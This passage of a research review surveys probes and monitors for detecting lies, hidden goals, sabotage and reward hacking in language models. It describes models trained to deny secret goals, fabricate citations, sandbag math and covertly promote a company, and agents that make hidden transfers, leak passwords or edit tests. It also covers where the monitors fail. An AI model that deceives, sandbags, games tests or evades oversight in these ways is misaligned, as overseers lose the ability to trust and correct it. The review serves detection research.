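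Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models of seven kinds from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. One kind secretly assumes that the user is a woman, one fabricates citations on AI safety, and one deliberately fails at math in English. Each reasons about its secret in the trace and denies it when asked. They kept only the denials where the trace showed that the model believed its denial was false.

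The models might have been reciting the traces they were trained on, so the researchers also tested them on tasks from outside the training data. Asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, the model that took its user for a woman chose the feminine "allée". The models with a secret about gender used it in 60% of such tasks when based on the older Qwen model and 78% when based on the newer one, compared with 49% for the best earlier model of this kind. The math models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems.

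Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors. The Apollo probe follows the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and averages its score over the answer's tokens. For the Did-You-Lie probe, they asked the model whether it lied in its last message and read the activation at the "yes" or "no". They trained this probe on conversations about which country a city is in, where the model had been honest, had lied and then confessed, or had lied and then denied it. The unrelated-questions detector needs no activations and instead classifies the pattern of probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" on 50 questions about other matters. The last detector was a trace monitor, GPT-5.5 Pro, which received the trace and the answer but not the system prompt.

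They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The two measures differ because balanced accuracy depends on the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues set to flag 1% of ordinary answers. A detector that catches 5% of lies and flags 1% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of only 0.52, however well it ranks the rest. The Apollo probe ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but the threshold did not suit these models.

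To find out why the detectors failed, Cooney and colleagues gave a Qwen model the gender secret in its system prompt instead of fine-tuning it. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions again did no better than chance, with balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51, so they can't detect this kind of lie whether or not the model was trained to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85, so its earlier weakness seems to come from the fine-tuning, which may have changed the activations the probe relies on.

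The trace monitor did best on the trained lies, scoring 0.82, but the test was biased in its favor because every lie in it had a trace that revealed the secret. Cooney and colleagues call this circular, since researchers must detect a lie by some method before they can label it, so their tests contain only lies that some method can detect. On prompted lies from older models that write no trace, such as Llama 3.3 70B, the same monitor scored only 0.52 to 0.60.

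All four detectors were better at detecting prompted lies from more capable models, across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors may be useful as one of several auditing tools, but cannot yet support a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a goal of escaping".

### A much larger training set

Hollinsworth and colleagues suspected that narrow training data and small probes had held back lie detectors. Their training set, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, and half of the transcripts contain a knowing falsehood. About 76% of the transcripts come from existing datasets with a follow-up question added. The original answer and the reply to the follow-up can each be true or false, in all four combinations, so a probe cannot identify a lie from a "Yes"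 alone. Another 18% come from families in which models lied in games, under pressure or after a long stretch of disreputable behavior. The rest cover special cases, such as extremely long conversations.

A fourth kind of probe, trained on this material in addition to linear, covariance and axial probes, replaces the linear probe's weighted sum with a small two-layer neural network.

The main test used SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated workplaces in which an agent does a job for a user while secretly pursuing a side task. In one run, a user back from a holiday in Cabo asked the agent to repay several friends. The agent also scheduled a $5,000 transfer to a stranger's account and labeled it "Cabo trip - resort fees". After each step, the researchers asked whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for, and scored the reply "No." against "Yes." The probe had to distinguish steps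 taken after the side task began from earlier steps and from steps in honest runs.

The best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest action-only monitor. On BashArena, where the side tasks include leaking passwords and disabling a firewall, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. The differences were larger at a strict threshold that flagged 1% of harmless steps. Of the steps taken after the side task had begun, the covariance probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more than a monitor built on Kimi K3, a much larger open-weight model. But when Kimi K3 was the agent, a monitor built on GPT-6.1 Sol caught more SHADE-Arena steps than any probe, if the monitor's refusals to judge a step count as alarms.

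The probes also had information that the monitors lacked. The monitors saw neither the trace nor the system prompt, which is where the agent received its secret instruction. The model had processed that instruction, so its activations could reflect it. This can't explain the whole result. For Qwen3.5-397B, the harmless steps comprised 11,021 from honest runs and 5,875 from runs with a side task that had not yet begun. A detector that recognized only the secret instruction would rank every later step above the first group and tie with the second, for an AUROC of

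(11,021 + 0.5 × 5,875) / 16,896 ≈ 0.83.

The probes therefore detected something about the actions themselves. But the comparison doesn't show that the probes would beat a monitor that can read the trace. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose monitors that see only the actions because they expect traces to become less informative.

The objection about role-play also applies to this test. The system prompt tells the agent that it is a penetration tester, someone hired to attack a system to find its weaknesses, and that the exercise is meant to test safety systems. The agent may not think it is deceiving anyone who matters. Its "No." is still false, so the result counts as detecting a falsehood, but it is weak evidence about an agent that deceives for its own reasons.

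On BashArena, the researchers asked more specifically whether the agent had acted towards a hidden side task. This raised the probes' AUROC on Qwen3.5-397B by 0.03 to 0.06 over the question used for SHADE-Arena, a gain far larger than the probes' lead over the monitors. An overseer who did not know what kind of misbehavior to expect might choose a less effective question. False alarms would also accumulate over a run. Honest runs by this agent on SHADE-Arena averaged about 31 steps, so if each step independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, about a quarter of honest runs would have at least one.

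Only 5.5% of FIBS transcripts include reasoning, which is an important weakness for monitoring reasoning models. When the researchers kept the reasoning traces that the formatting normally deletes, every probe's AUROC on Nemotron-3 Nano, a small model, fell by 0.13 to 0.17, to between 0.47 and 0.60. On the largest Nemotron model, AUROC changed by less than 0.02. Probes trained almost entirely on text without reasoning may still work on large models that reason, but the evidence comes from very few models.

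Zhang and colleagues also trained linear probes on agents' reports, but less directly, using the activations of an open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed transcripts written by Gemini models. The probe for explicit false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, but caught only 18.9% of the misleading runs when 1% of neutral turns were flagged, and 56.8% at 2%. These figures are rough because only 37 runs were positive. At best, such a probe shows that another model, given the same text, represents the report as false. It therefore detects contextual falsehoods and can't show what Gemini believed.

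### Falsehoods that the conversation does not reveal

Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested their probes on introspective falsehoods. In one test, they took exam questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten and added a note that the answer key listed a particular letter. On a question about the Paleolithic, Qwen3.5-397B always chose C on its own. When told that the key listed D, the model wrote an argument for D that did not mention the key. The researchers removed the trace, asked whether the model would have given the same answer without the key, and used the probes to score the false answer "Yes." The axial probe's AUROC was close to 1 on Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters. With a threshold fixed in advance on FIBS data, it caught 53–97% of the lies on most of the larger models and flagged at most 7% of honest answers. On the two smallest models, the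 axial and covariance probes flagged 20–97% of honest answers, too many for that threshold to be useful.

Another test used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often repeat official positions. All four probes separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers used only the answers that a judge rated clearly deceptive or clearly truthful, which excluded 81–92% of the answers. The truthful answers also came from only 2 to 22 of the questions, depending on the model, so a probe could do well partly by telling the questions apart, much as a correctness probe can do well by detecting difficulty.

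The hidden-goal tests used seven of the models that Cooney and colleagues had trained and a new one, described below. Each model lied by denying its own goal and answered honestly when it denied the other models' goals. The researchers removed the traces, appended "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the axial probe with the model's self-report. The self-report is the log of the ratio between the probabilities the model gives to "No" and to "Yes". It requires no training or access to activations.

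| Secret | AUROC, axial probe | AUROC, self-report | Lies caught by probe at 2% false alarms | Lies caught by self-report at 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes a GPU company to some customers | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |
| Steers users away from harming animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Fabricates citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
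| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
| Fails at math in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |

For hidden goals, the median AUROC was 90.8% for the probe and 91.3% for the self-report. So most of what the probe found was also available from the model's output probabilities, even though the model had denied the goal in words. The probe was clearly better at catching flattery but clearly worse on gender. On the agent tests, the best probe caught more cases than the self-report at a 1% false-positive rate.

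The lies and the honest denials in the table also concern different goals, so some of the scores could reflect the topic. In a comparison without that difference, two models denied the same goal, which only one of them had, and the axial probe told their denials apart with an AUROC of 0.995.

### Why the two studies disagree

Cooney and colleagues found probes largely ineffective on models that Hollinsworth and colleagues could mostly read with probes. Some of the disagreement comes from the measures, since a balanced accuracy of 0.65 can't be compared directly with an AUROC of 0.91. But a gap remains when both studies use AUROC. In a comparison that Hollinsworth and colleagues designed to resemble the earlier test, with the traces left in and no follow-up question, their axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe.

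To see how much the probe's design contributed, they also scored simple linear probes trained on FIBS, each reading one layer at the last token of the answer. At the four deeper layers, these reached medians of 0.74 to 0.86. The design therefore accounts for a little under half of the gap at the best layer and all of it at the worst. The rest could come from the training data, which covered 28 families in one study and questions about cities in the other. The studies also differed in their questions, the honest answers they used for comparison, and where the probes read. Cooney and colleagues averaged over two Qwen versions, while Hollinsworth and colleagues used one. Nobody has tested these differences separately. On the model that fails at math, the older probe scored slightly higher, at about 0.74 compared with 0.70.

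The two probes differ less in practice than in AUROC. At a 2% false-positive rate, the axial probe caught a median of 40% of the lies about hidden goals, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about (0.40 + 0.98) / 2 = 0.69. This is not far above the Did-You-Lie probe's 0.65. An auditor who needed to be confident that a model had no hidden goal could not rely on either probe.

### Lies that the model may not believe to be lies

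Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the new model so that the same denial would be a lie in one setting and arguably true in another. If its system prompt lists the user as an enterprise customer, the model steers users who ask about GPUs towards Bird Labs, a fictional GPU rental company, and denies doing so. If the prompt lists the user as a free customer, the model behaves as it did before this training. On new questions about GPUs, it recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 answers to enterprise customers and in none of 159 answers to free customers.

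The axial probe caught 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers at a false-positive rate of 2%. It flagged only 2% of the denials to free customers at the same threshold, and its AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.745. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona with each kind of customer, and that the free-tier persona does not believe it has a hidden goal. This fits the model's behavior and its training, which kept its free-tier answers close to those of the original model. They define belief as dependent on context, so the free-tier denial need not be a knowing falsehood. It would still mislead an auditor, because the same model will promote Bird Labs as soon as one line of the prompt changes. An AUROC of 0.745 is well above chance, so the free-tier denials still differed from honest answers, but the experiment does not establish why.

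The model that fails at math is harder to explain. Its denials were lies by Cooney and colleagues' standard, because its traces mention the underperformance, but the axial probe caught only 5% of them. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe may be right and the denials mislabeled. They note that this model tends to write that it is "trained to underperform", whereas other models write that they know or do something, so it may not regard the behavior as its own. They also had the model answer a math problem in the previous turn, so the conversation contained an example of deliberate failure when it denied failing. The AUROC then rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

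That rise may also have occurred because, with a wrong answer in view, the denial contradicts something in the conversation, which makes it more like the contextual falsehoods the probe was trained on. Other methods also did better than the probe on the original denials. The model's self-report scored 0.72, and an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, scored 0.80, though it reads every layer and is far larger than a probe. The activations therefore contained information about these lies that the probe missed. If a missed lie can always be explained by saying that the model didn't believe its statement was false, no result could show that the probe had failed, so the belief has to be established without the probe.

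## Whether a harmful response or action is coming

A lie detector checks a statement the model has already made. To prevent harm, an overseer needs a warning while the model is still reasoning or writing code. Researchers have trained probes on unfinished traces, labeling each trace with what the model went on to do. They often say these probes read the model's intentions, a much stronger claim than most of the experiments support.

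### Forecast, plan and intention

Suppose a coding agent gets stuck on a failing test and deletes it twenty steps later. A probe that gave a high score at the start made a correct forecast, but it may have detected only that the task was hard, if this agent tends to delete tests on hard tasks. The correct forecast therefore doesn't show that the agent was already planning to delete the test.

The agent has a represented plan if its early activations already encode the later step, "delete the test", and that encoding helps produce the steps in between. To check for a plan, researchers can replace "delete the test" with "hard-code the expected output" in the early activations and make no further changes. If the agent has a plan, it should then go on to hard-code the output.

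An intention also requires a goal. For example, the agent deletes the test to get a passing grade, and adapts when circumstances change. If someone locks the test file, an agent that intends to cheat will look for another way to cheat, whereas one that only has a habit of deleting tests may carry on with the task. Smith and colleagues wanted the same kind of evidence for deception, which is behavior that changes in the right way when the situation does.

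A probe trained on outcomes can show only that the outcome is predictable, because its training favors any feature that correlates with the outcome, whatever role that feature plays in the model. If a model complies with 80 of 100 requests about drugs and 20 of 100 about weapons, a probe that detects only the subject of the request would reach an AUROC of 0.80. The probe could do so before the model had written any of its trace, when the model may not have any plan. Similarly, a probe that detects only difficulty can seem to detect correctness.

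A forecast is enough for some purposes, such as blocking responses that are likely to be harmful. But a forecast based on the subject is no evidence that the model is malicious, and it will fail when a model misbehaves on a subject where it usually behaves well.

### Predicting an unsafe response

Chan and colleagues asked whether activations predict a harmful response better than the text of the trace does, and much of this work takes up the same question. They studied five open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Three were from the s1.1 series, which learned to reason from 1,000 worked science and mathematics problems, and two were distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. Such training tends to make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests than it was before. The study drew its requests from three public tests of refusal, StrongReject, SORRY-Bench and HarmBench.

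They compared their linear probe, trained on activations at the ends of sentences, with several monitors that read the text. These included the OpenAI models GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini, and ModernBERT, a small language model they fine-tuned on labeled traces. They also applied each benchmark's own harmfulness classifier to the trace and recruited seven computer science graduate students as human readers.

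The main measure was F1, with "safe" as the class to find. It combines precision, the share of responses called safe that really are safe, with recall, the share of safe responses that the monitor finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

On StrongReject with s1.1-7B, the probe scored 69.1 out of 100, compared with 52.1 for GPT-4.1-nano, 51.8 for the best harmfulness classifier, 43.6 for ModernBERT and 27.0 for random guessing. The probe also outscored the best text monitor tested on SORRY-Bench (71.1 to 52.0) and HarmBench (73.7 to 65.0).

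An F1 score near 70 still leaves many errors. If 27 of 100 responses are safe, a monitor could reach that score by labeling 30 responses safe, 20 of which are actually safe. The other 10, a third of the responses it cleared, would be harmful.

F1 also depends on each monitor's threshold. The area under the precision-recall curve avoids this by summarizing precision across all thresholds, but it can't be computed for GPT-4.1-nano, which gave only a verdict. The table compares the probe on StrongReject with the best text monitor for each measure.

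| Model | F1, probe | F1, best text monitor | Area, probe | Area, best text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 69.1 | 52.1 | 73.3 | 58.7 |
| s1.1-14B | 54.8 | 46.8 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| s1.1-32B | 75.1 | 66.6 | 83.1 | 76.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.3 | 44.0 | 52.7 | 53.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.0 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 61.1 |

On the two distilled models, a text classifier matched or beat the probe on area under the curve, even though it had been trained to recognize harmful text and never to predict these models' responses. The probe's higher F1 on those models therefore probably came largely from a better threshold, which it could learn from the labeled examples.

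The human readers did poorly. Those who had studied 100 labeled examples reached an F1 of 52 and an accuracy of 76%, and those who had seen none reached 57 and 78%. Always answering "unsafe" would have given an accuracy of about 73% on the full dataset. One reader estimated that studying the examples properly would take at least 12 hours. Some had looked for words such as "illegal" and found that these did not reliably predict a refusal.

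In one reasoning trace, an s1.1 model considered both sides, wrote that the task was illegal and that it should not answer, and then gave harmful instructions. Other traces contained harmful material but ended in a refusal. A reader who takes the model's remarks about the law at face value will mispredict the final response in both kinds of case.

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini came out in April 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced them, so the comparison is a poor guide to how a probe would do against a current trace monitor. The models under study also received no safety training after learning to reason, so contradictions between trace and response may be more common in them than in commercial models.

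### How early the forecast works

Chan and colleagues then tried to predict the response that would follow a full trace using only the beginning of the trace. They trained separate probes for different distances between the end of the partial trace and the response. Given 30 to 40 sentences, these probes predicted a response 50 sentences away with an F1 of about 50 to 60. Given five sentences or fewer, their F1 for distant responses was 35 to 40. A probe trained only on complete traces did better on partial traces than the probes trained for specific distances.

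They suggest that the model may largely decide early whether to comply, and that later sentences mostly elaborate on that decision. But the probe already had an F1 of about 50 before the first sentence of the trace, so part of the signal came from the request. The score rose to between 75 and 80 by the end of the trace, so the activations also gained information as the model reasoned. Comparing traces that responded to the same request would separate the two sources, as it did for difficulty and correctness.

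A forecast made in the middle of a trace can also fail because of a change at the very end. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) used a linear probe to score, at every token, how likely the model was to refuse. In models that often comply with harmful requests, the score rose during the trace, stayed high, and then fell sharply over the last few tokens, which mark the end of the reasoning. The score fell little or not at all at the same tokens in models that refuse more reliably, so the tokens themselves can't fully explain the drop. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the drop was smaller and the models refused more often.

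They describe the high plateau as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses. However, they trained the probe on refusals of harmful requests and normal answers to ordinary chats, so it could separate the two groups just by detecting whether a request was harmful. The plateau may therefore mean only that the model had recognized the request as harmful, which it could do without intending to refuse.

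Their next experiment provides stronger evidence about the collapse. Among the attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, they found a small group that pushed the refusal score down. Disabling as few as 3% of these heads brought the rate of successful attacks below 10%. The heads therefore help cause the compliance, but this doesn't show that the model had intended to refuse before the heads acted.

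### Scoring every token

If the score changes this much during a trace, how it changes might be informative. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* tests this with a probe that gives a score after every token, producing a curve for each trace. The probe reads 12 to 14 layers and keeps the highest value each feature has reached so far. The score can still fall, because increases in some features lower it.

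Two invented traces show what a single reading at the end would miss:

| Share of trace read | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trace | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Second trace | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Both curves end at 0.6, which is the first curve's peak but a third below the second's peak of 0.9. The researchers computed dozens of such features, including slopes, peaks, falls and the time spent above a threshold. They then trained a second classifier on these features to predict whether the response would be harmful.

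The tests covered every pairing of four training collections with four test collections on seven models, 112 combinations in all. The curve raised AUROC by an average of 0.217 in the 34 combinations where the single reading scored below 0.70, but added little where the single reading was already good. For Qwen3-14B, for example, the curve raised AUROC from 0.726 to 0.810 on Aegis, an unfamiliar collection, but only from 0.959 to 0.967 on the test portion of WildGuardMix, the collection used for training.

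The curve's shape may not account for all of the improvement. The researchers had trained the probe on existing labeled texts, but they trained the second classifier on what each model actually did. On the WildGuardMix test, a single reading from the original probe averaged about 0.92 over the seven models, and the curve averaged about 0.96. A single reading from a probe trained directly on the models' own behavior also averaged about 0.96, so on that test the curve mainly made up for less relevant training data. The curve is still useful because fitting the second classifier takes much less compute than training a new probe with tens of millions of parameters. The most informative features for harm also described where the curve ended up, including its last value.

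The probe's success after training on ready-made texts is good evidence that it can forecast a harmful response without detecting a plan to produce one. Its training examples were existing conversations placed in a template, followed by the words "The above content is", so none of them captured a model deciding whether to produce something harmful. The probe still predicted harmful responses from the five Llama and Qwen models with an AUROC of 0.945 to 0.966. Recognizing harmful subject matter was enough, partly because WildGuardMix also contains harmless requests. Chan and colleagues tested only harmful requests, which is a harder task.

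The probe matters most when the trace and the response disagree, which happened in 3% to 12% of cases. The single reading and the curve each caught roughly 40% of these disagreements at a false-positive rate of 5%. The curve did better in six of eight comparisons, but the groups were too small for the difference to be significant.

The researchers also tested three newer language models as text monitors. The best had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.88, depending on which model it was monitoring. The probe scored higher in every case, though only slightly for the largest Gemma model. But the language models received only the trace, while the probe's activations also reflected the user's request. The language models were also told to answer in one word. A monitor that saw the request and could reason before answering would probably do better.

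The probe forecast harm better with more of the trace, up to about 1,000 tokens. But on mathematics, error forecasts were nearly at their best after the first 5% of the trace. A probe that mostly detects difficulty would produce that pattern, as Bulut found for correctness.

### Reward hacking: what the labels mean

A harmful request is visible in the prompt, but reward hacking can occur on any ordinary task. An agent might edit a test so that faulty code passes, or write code that recognizes the test's examples and prints the expected answers. In their sabotage tests, Hollinsworth and colleagues scored steps that an agent had already taken. Other researchers have tried to detect hacking while the model is still writing.

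In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned two versions each of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon3 7B. They trained one version on ordinary instructions and the other on School of Reward Hacks, a collection of examples of exploiting a scoring rule. They passed activations from the last four layers through sparse autoencoders and trained a linear classifier on the features. The monitor averaged the classifier's scores over all tokens and flagged a response if the average was at least 0.5.

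The labels recorded only which version wrote a response, so an honest answer from the hacking version counted as hacking. The classifier could therefore succeed by detecting traces of the fine-tuning, such as a change in style. As a partial check, Wilhelm and colleagues trained further versions on mixtures containing 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples and had GPT-4o judge the answers. The monitor's average score rose with the share of hacking examples, and its F1 against GPT-4o's judgments ranged from 0.760 to 0.946 on these mixtures.

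Those F1 scores are hard to interpret without knowing how often each version hacked. If 90% of a model's answers were hacks, a monitor that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.95. The rising average could also reflect style rather than hacking, because more hacking examples also mean more exposure to that collection's style.

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) labeled behavior instead. They collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems. The model had up to three turns and received feedback from visible tests after each one. In one setting it could edit the test file, and in the other the file was read-only. GPT-5.4 examined the final code and tests for shortcuts, and human auditors agreed with the final labels in 97% of the 305 cases they checked.

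They separated attempted shortcuts from successful ones. An attempt succeeds if the code passes the visible tests but fails a hidden set. An agent that deletes one test and still fails another has attempted a shortcut but not succeeded. When the agent could edit the test file, only 294 of the 11,003 shortcuts in the training data succeeded. A probe trained to detect success therefore learned from more than 10,000 shortcuts labeled as harmless.

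With editable tests, monitors trained on successful shortcuts ranked attempts with an AUROC of 0.133 to 0.650, mostly worse than chance, while the same kinds of monitor trained on attempts reached 0.962 to 0.998. Jiang and colleagues computed the AUROC separately for each problem and averaged the results, because cheating is more tempting on some problems and this could have inflated the scores. Counting attempts also brings the label closer to the everyday idea of intention, since a person can intend something and fail. But the label still describes files, and a model could produce the same files out of habit.

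Their experiments also provide some evidence on whether the agent intended to cheat. The original instructions told it to make the tests pass "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY". When the researchers removed that phrase but still let the agent edit the tests, it took shortcuts in 19.5% of attempts, slightly more than the 16.3% with the phrase. When the test file was read-only and the instructions no longer permitted shortcuts, the rate was 0.9%. The agent could still have cheated by hard-coding the answers, but it hardly ever did. The two settings used different problems, so the comparison is rough, but the agent seems to have edited the tests more because it could than because it was set on cheating.

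### How early reward hacking shows up

Wilhelm and colleagues had their models reason for 64 to 512 tokens and tracked the monitor's score as the text grew. In Llama, the score was high at first and then declined. In Qwen, it rose towards the end. In Falcon, it rose late for versions trained on few hacking examples and was more even for the other versions. These patterns held across reasoning lengths. Because of how the labels were made, the patterns show when each model most resembled its hacking version, which may not be when it began to hack. If the score does reflect hacking, an overseer of the Qwen model would get little early warning.

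Jiang and colleagues measured timing against labels of actual behavior. Their main probe scores each token using two layers and averages the eight highest scores. They trained it on complete turns and applied it to unfinished ones. The table gives its AUROC for the agent's final turn.

| Share of final turn written | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editable tests | 0.887 | 0.896 | 0.940 | 0.950 | 0.975 | 0.981 |
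| Read-only tests | 0.623 | 0.716 | 0.873 | 0.946 | 0.995 | 0.997 |

The high early score with editable tests is less impressive than it looks because the agent's context includes its previous turns and the current test file, which contain evidence of any earlier tampering. With read-only tests, the probe was only moderately better than chance at first and improved as the agent wrote its code.

By the middle of a turn, the agent may already have written the shortcut. Jiang and colleagues measured time from the end of the turn rather than the start of the shortcut, and they acknowledge that their results do not establish detection before the act. Each turn was also limited to 600 tokens, which left little room for a long reasoning trace. The experiment shows that a probe can recognize a shortcut while the agent is writing it, which is useful for stopping the code from running, but it does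 not show that the agent planned the shortcut in advance.

Once the turn is complete, simple checks of the files do nearly as well as the probe. A classifier using 22 features of the code and tests, such as whether the agent had removed test cases, had an overall AUROC of 0.985, compared with 0.987 for the probe. The file checks did better when the agent could edit the tests, while the probe did better when the tests were read-only. Combining the file checks with several probes raised the AUROC to 0.997 and caught 99% of shortcuts at a false-positive rate of 1%.

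A smaller experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, had a similar result. Its author trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on arithmetic problems with a deliberate bug in the program that checked the answers. Probes detected the hacking almost perfectly, but so did simple checks of the output, such as string matching. The model had learned only crude hacks, so the experiment doesn't show whether probes would help with subtle ones.

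In agents, the same activation score can also mean different things in different situations. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* used activations to score reward hacking in agents acting in a simulated household and an online shop. The agents ran on models fine-tuned on School of Reward Hacks. The models' tendency to hack carried over to the actions they chose as agents, especially where the environment offered an easy way to exploit the reward. The paper concludes that a monitor needs to consider the context in which the agent is deciding as well as its activation scores.

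*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Qu, 2026) comes closest to providing evidence of a plan. Qu compressed a coding model's changing activations into a few summary states and prepared a monitor on an early version of the model, without using any model-written hacks. When further training made hacking more common, the unchanged monitor detected it and located it within the response. The sequence of states showed the model shifting from solving the problem to reasoning about an exploit and then to carrying it out.

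Qu also used these states to steer the model as it wrote, which suppressed hacking and preserved successful honest answers. The states therefore capture something that affects the behavior, which prediction alone could not show. But the steering acted while the model wrote, as in the experiments on early answers, so this result does not show that the model had planned the hack beforehand.

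## Influences on the answer that the trace does not mention

An unstated influence is something in the prompt or situation that changes a model's answer but that its reasoning trace does not mention. For example, a user asks which of two funds to buy and mentions that a friend likes the second. The model recommends the second because of the friend's preference, but its trace discusses only fees and past returns. Every sentence in the trace may be true, in which case a detector of knowing falsehoods would not flag it. The model would be lying only if it knowingly denied the friend's influence, as in the answer-key test by Hollinsworth and colleagues.

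An unstated influence is also different from an answer that settles early. A model can settle on 56 as soon as it reads "7 × 8", without any outside influence. And the friend's opinion might slightly bias each step of the comparison, so that the answer settles only at the end of the trace.

Researchers test whether a cue influences an answer by running the same question with and without the cue and checking whether the answer changes. A single pair of runs is weak evidence if the model samples its words at random. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) took mathematics problems that a model had got wrong and added a hint towards the right answer. They kept the cases in which the model then got the answer right without mentioning the hint. When they reran those problems without the hint, the model solved 59% of them, so many of the changes could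 have happened by chance. Comparing success rates over many runs, as Bürger and colleagues did with patient records, avoids this problem.

### Motivated reasoning

*Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) studied motivated reasoning, in which a model produces reasoning to support an answer that a hint led it to. Mirtaheri and Belkin tested Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, and Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B with instructions to think step by step. The multiple-choice questions covered general knowledge, algebra, science and common sense. Each model always output its most likely next token, which removes the randomness of sampling.

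For every question, the researchers hinted at each option in turn, in three different ways. A sycophancy hint stated that an expert favored the option. A consistency hint put the option into an earlier reply that the model had supposedly written. A metadata hint placed it in a tag labeled "correct-choice". They then compared the answers with and without the hint:

| Answer without hint | Hinted option | Answer with hint | Label |
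|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | B | Motivated |
| A | B | A | Resistant |
| A | A | A | Aligned |

Consistency hints changed answers most often. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that reasoning models also acknowledge them least, in 35.5% of cases where the hint influenced the answer, compared with 69.9% for metadata hints. Mirtaheri and Belkin removed traces containing the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata", but did not filter the traces that followed consistency hints, so some of those may mention the earlier reply.

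A resistant answer is easy to recognize because it differs from the hint. The harder task is to separate motivated from aligned answers, since both match the hint. For this, the researchers used a nonlinear probe called a recursive feature machine, which scores a new activation x by its similarity to each training activation x′:

K(x, x′) = exp(−√((x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′)) / L).

The matrix M sets how much each direction counts, and L sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The probe's score is a weighted sum of these similarities. After each round of fitting, the method recomputes M to give more weight to directions along which the score changes steeply, and repeats this ten times. This probe usually did better than a linear probe, though not for Llama at the end of the trace.

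The trace monitor was GPT-5-nano, a small language model. It received the hinted prompt, the full trace, the answer and a description of the hint, and estimated the probability that the hint had determined the answer. A probe applied to the activation at the end of the trace had a higher AUROC than the monitor for all three models, though the difference was smaller for Llama. A probe applied to the activation before the first word of the trace did about as well as the monitor. Mirtaheri and Belkin also tested how well this early probe distinguished motivated cases from aligned and resistant cases combined, and its AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.82.

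Another set of probes predicted which option the hint pointed to. At the end of traces that had passed the filter, they were right more than 86% of the time for Qwen and Gemma, compared with 20% or 25% for guessing. They were often right even when the model had not followed the hint, so finding the hint in the activations does not show that it influenced the answer. On general-knowledge questions with an expert's hint, accuracy for Qwen was 99% at the start of the trace, near chance in the middle and 95% near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model re-engages with the hint as it approaches its answer. A transformer can attend to the prompt from any later token, so the drop in the middle does not mean that the model had lost access to the hint.

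The probe may also have done well by detecting that the hinted option was implausible, which could be easier than detecting the hint's influence. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 four-option questions right without a hint and follows every hint it receives. Of its 400 hinted answers, 100 are aligned, and 80 of those are right. The other 300 are motivated, and 280 of those are wrong. A detector given only whether each answer was right would separate the two groups with an AUROC of 0.87. Real models don't follow every hint, so the true figure would differ. Mirtaheri and Belkin did not compare the probe with a detector of this kind. A stronger monitor that solved each question itself could use the same clue.

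In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) removed this clue by always hinting at the correct answer. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to follow such hints and tested several detectors on unfamiliar questions. In mathematics, a probe on the answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.91, only slightly better than a fine-tuned text classifier (0.89) and a prompted language model (0.87). On questions about social situations, the probe scored 0.76, the classifier 0.64 and the prompted model 0.62.

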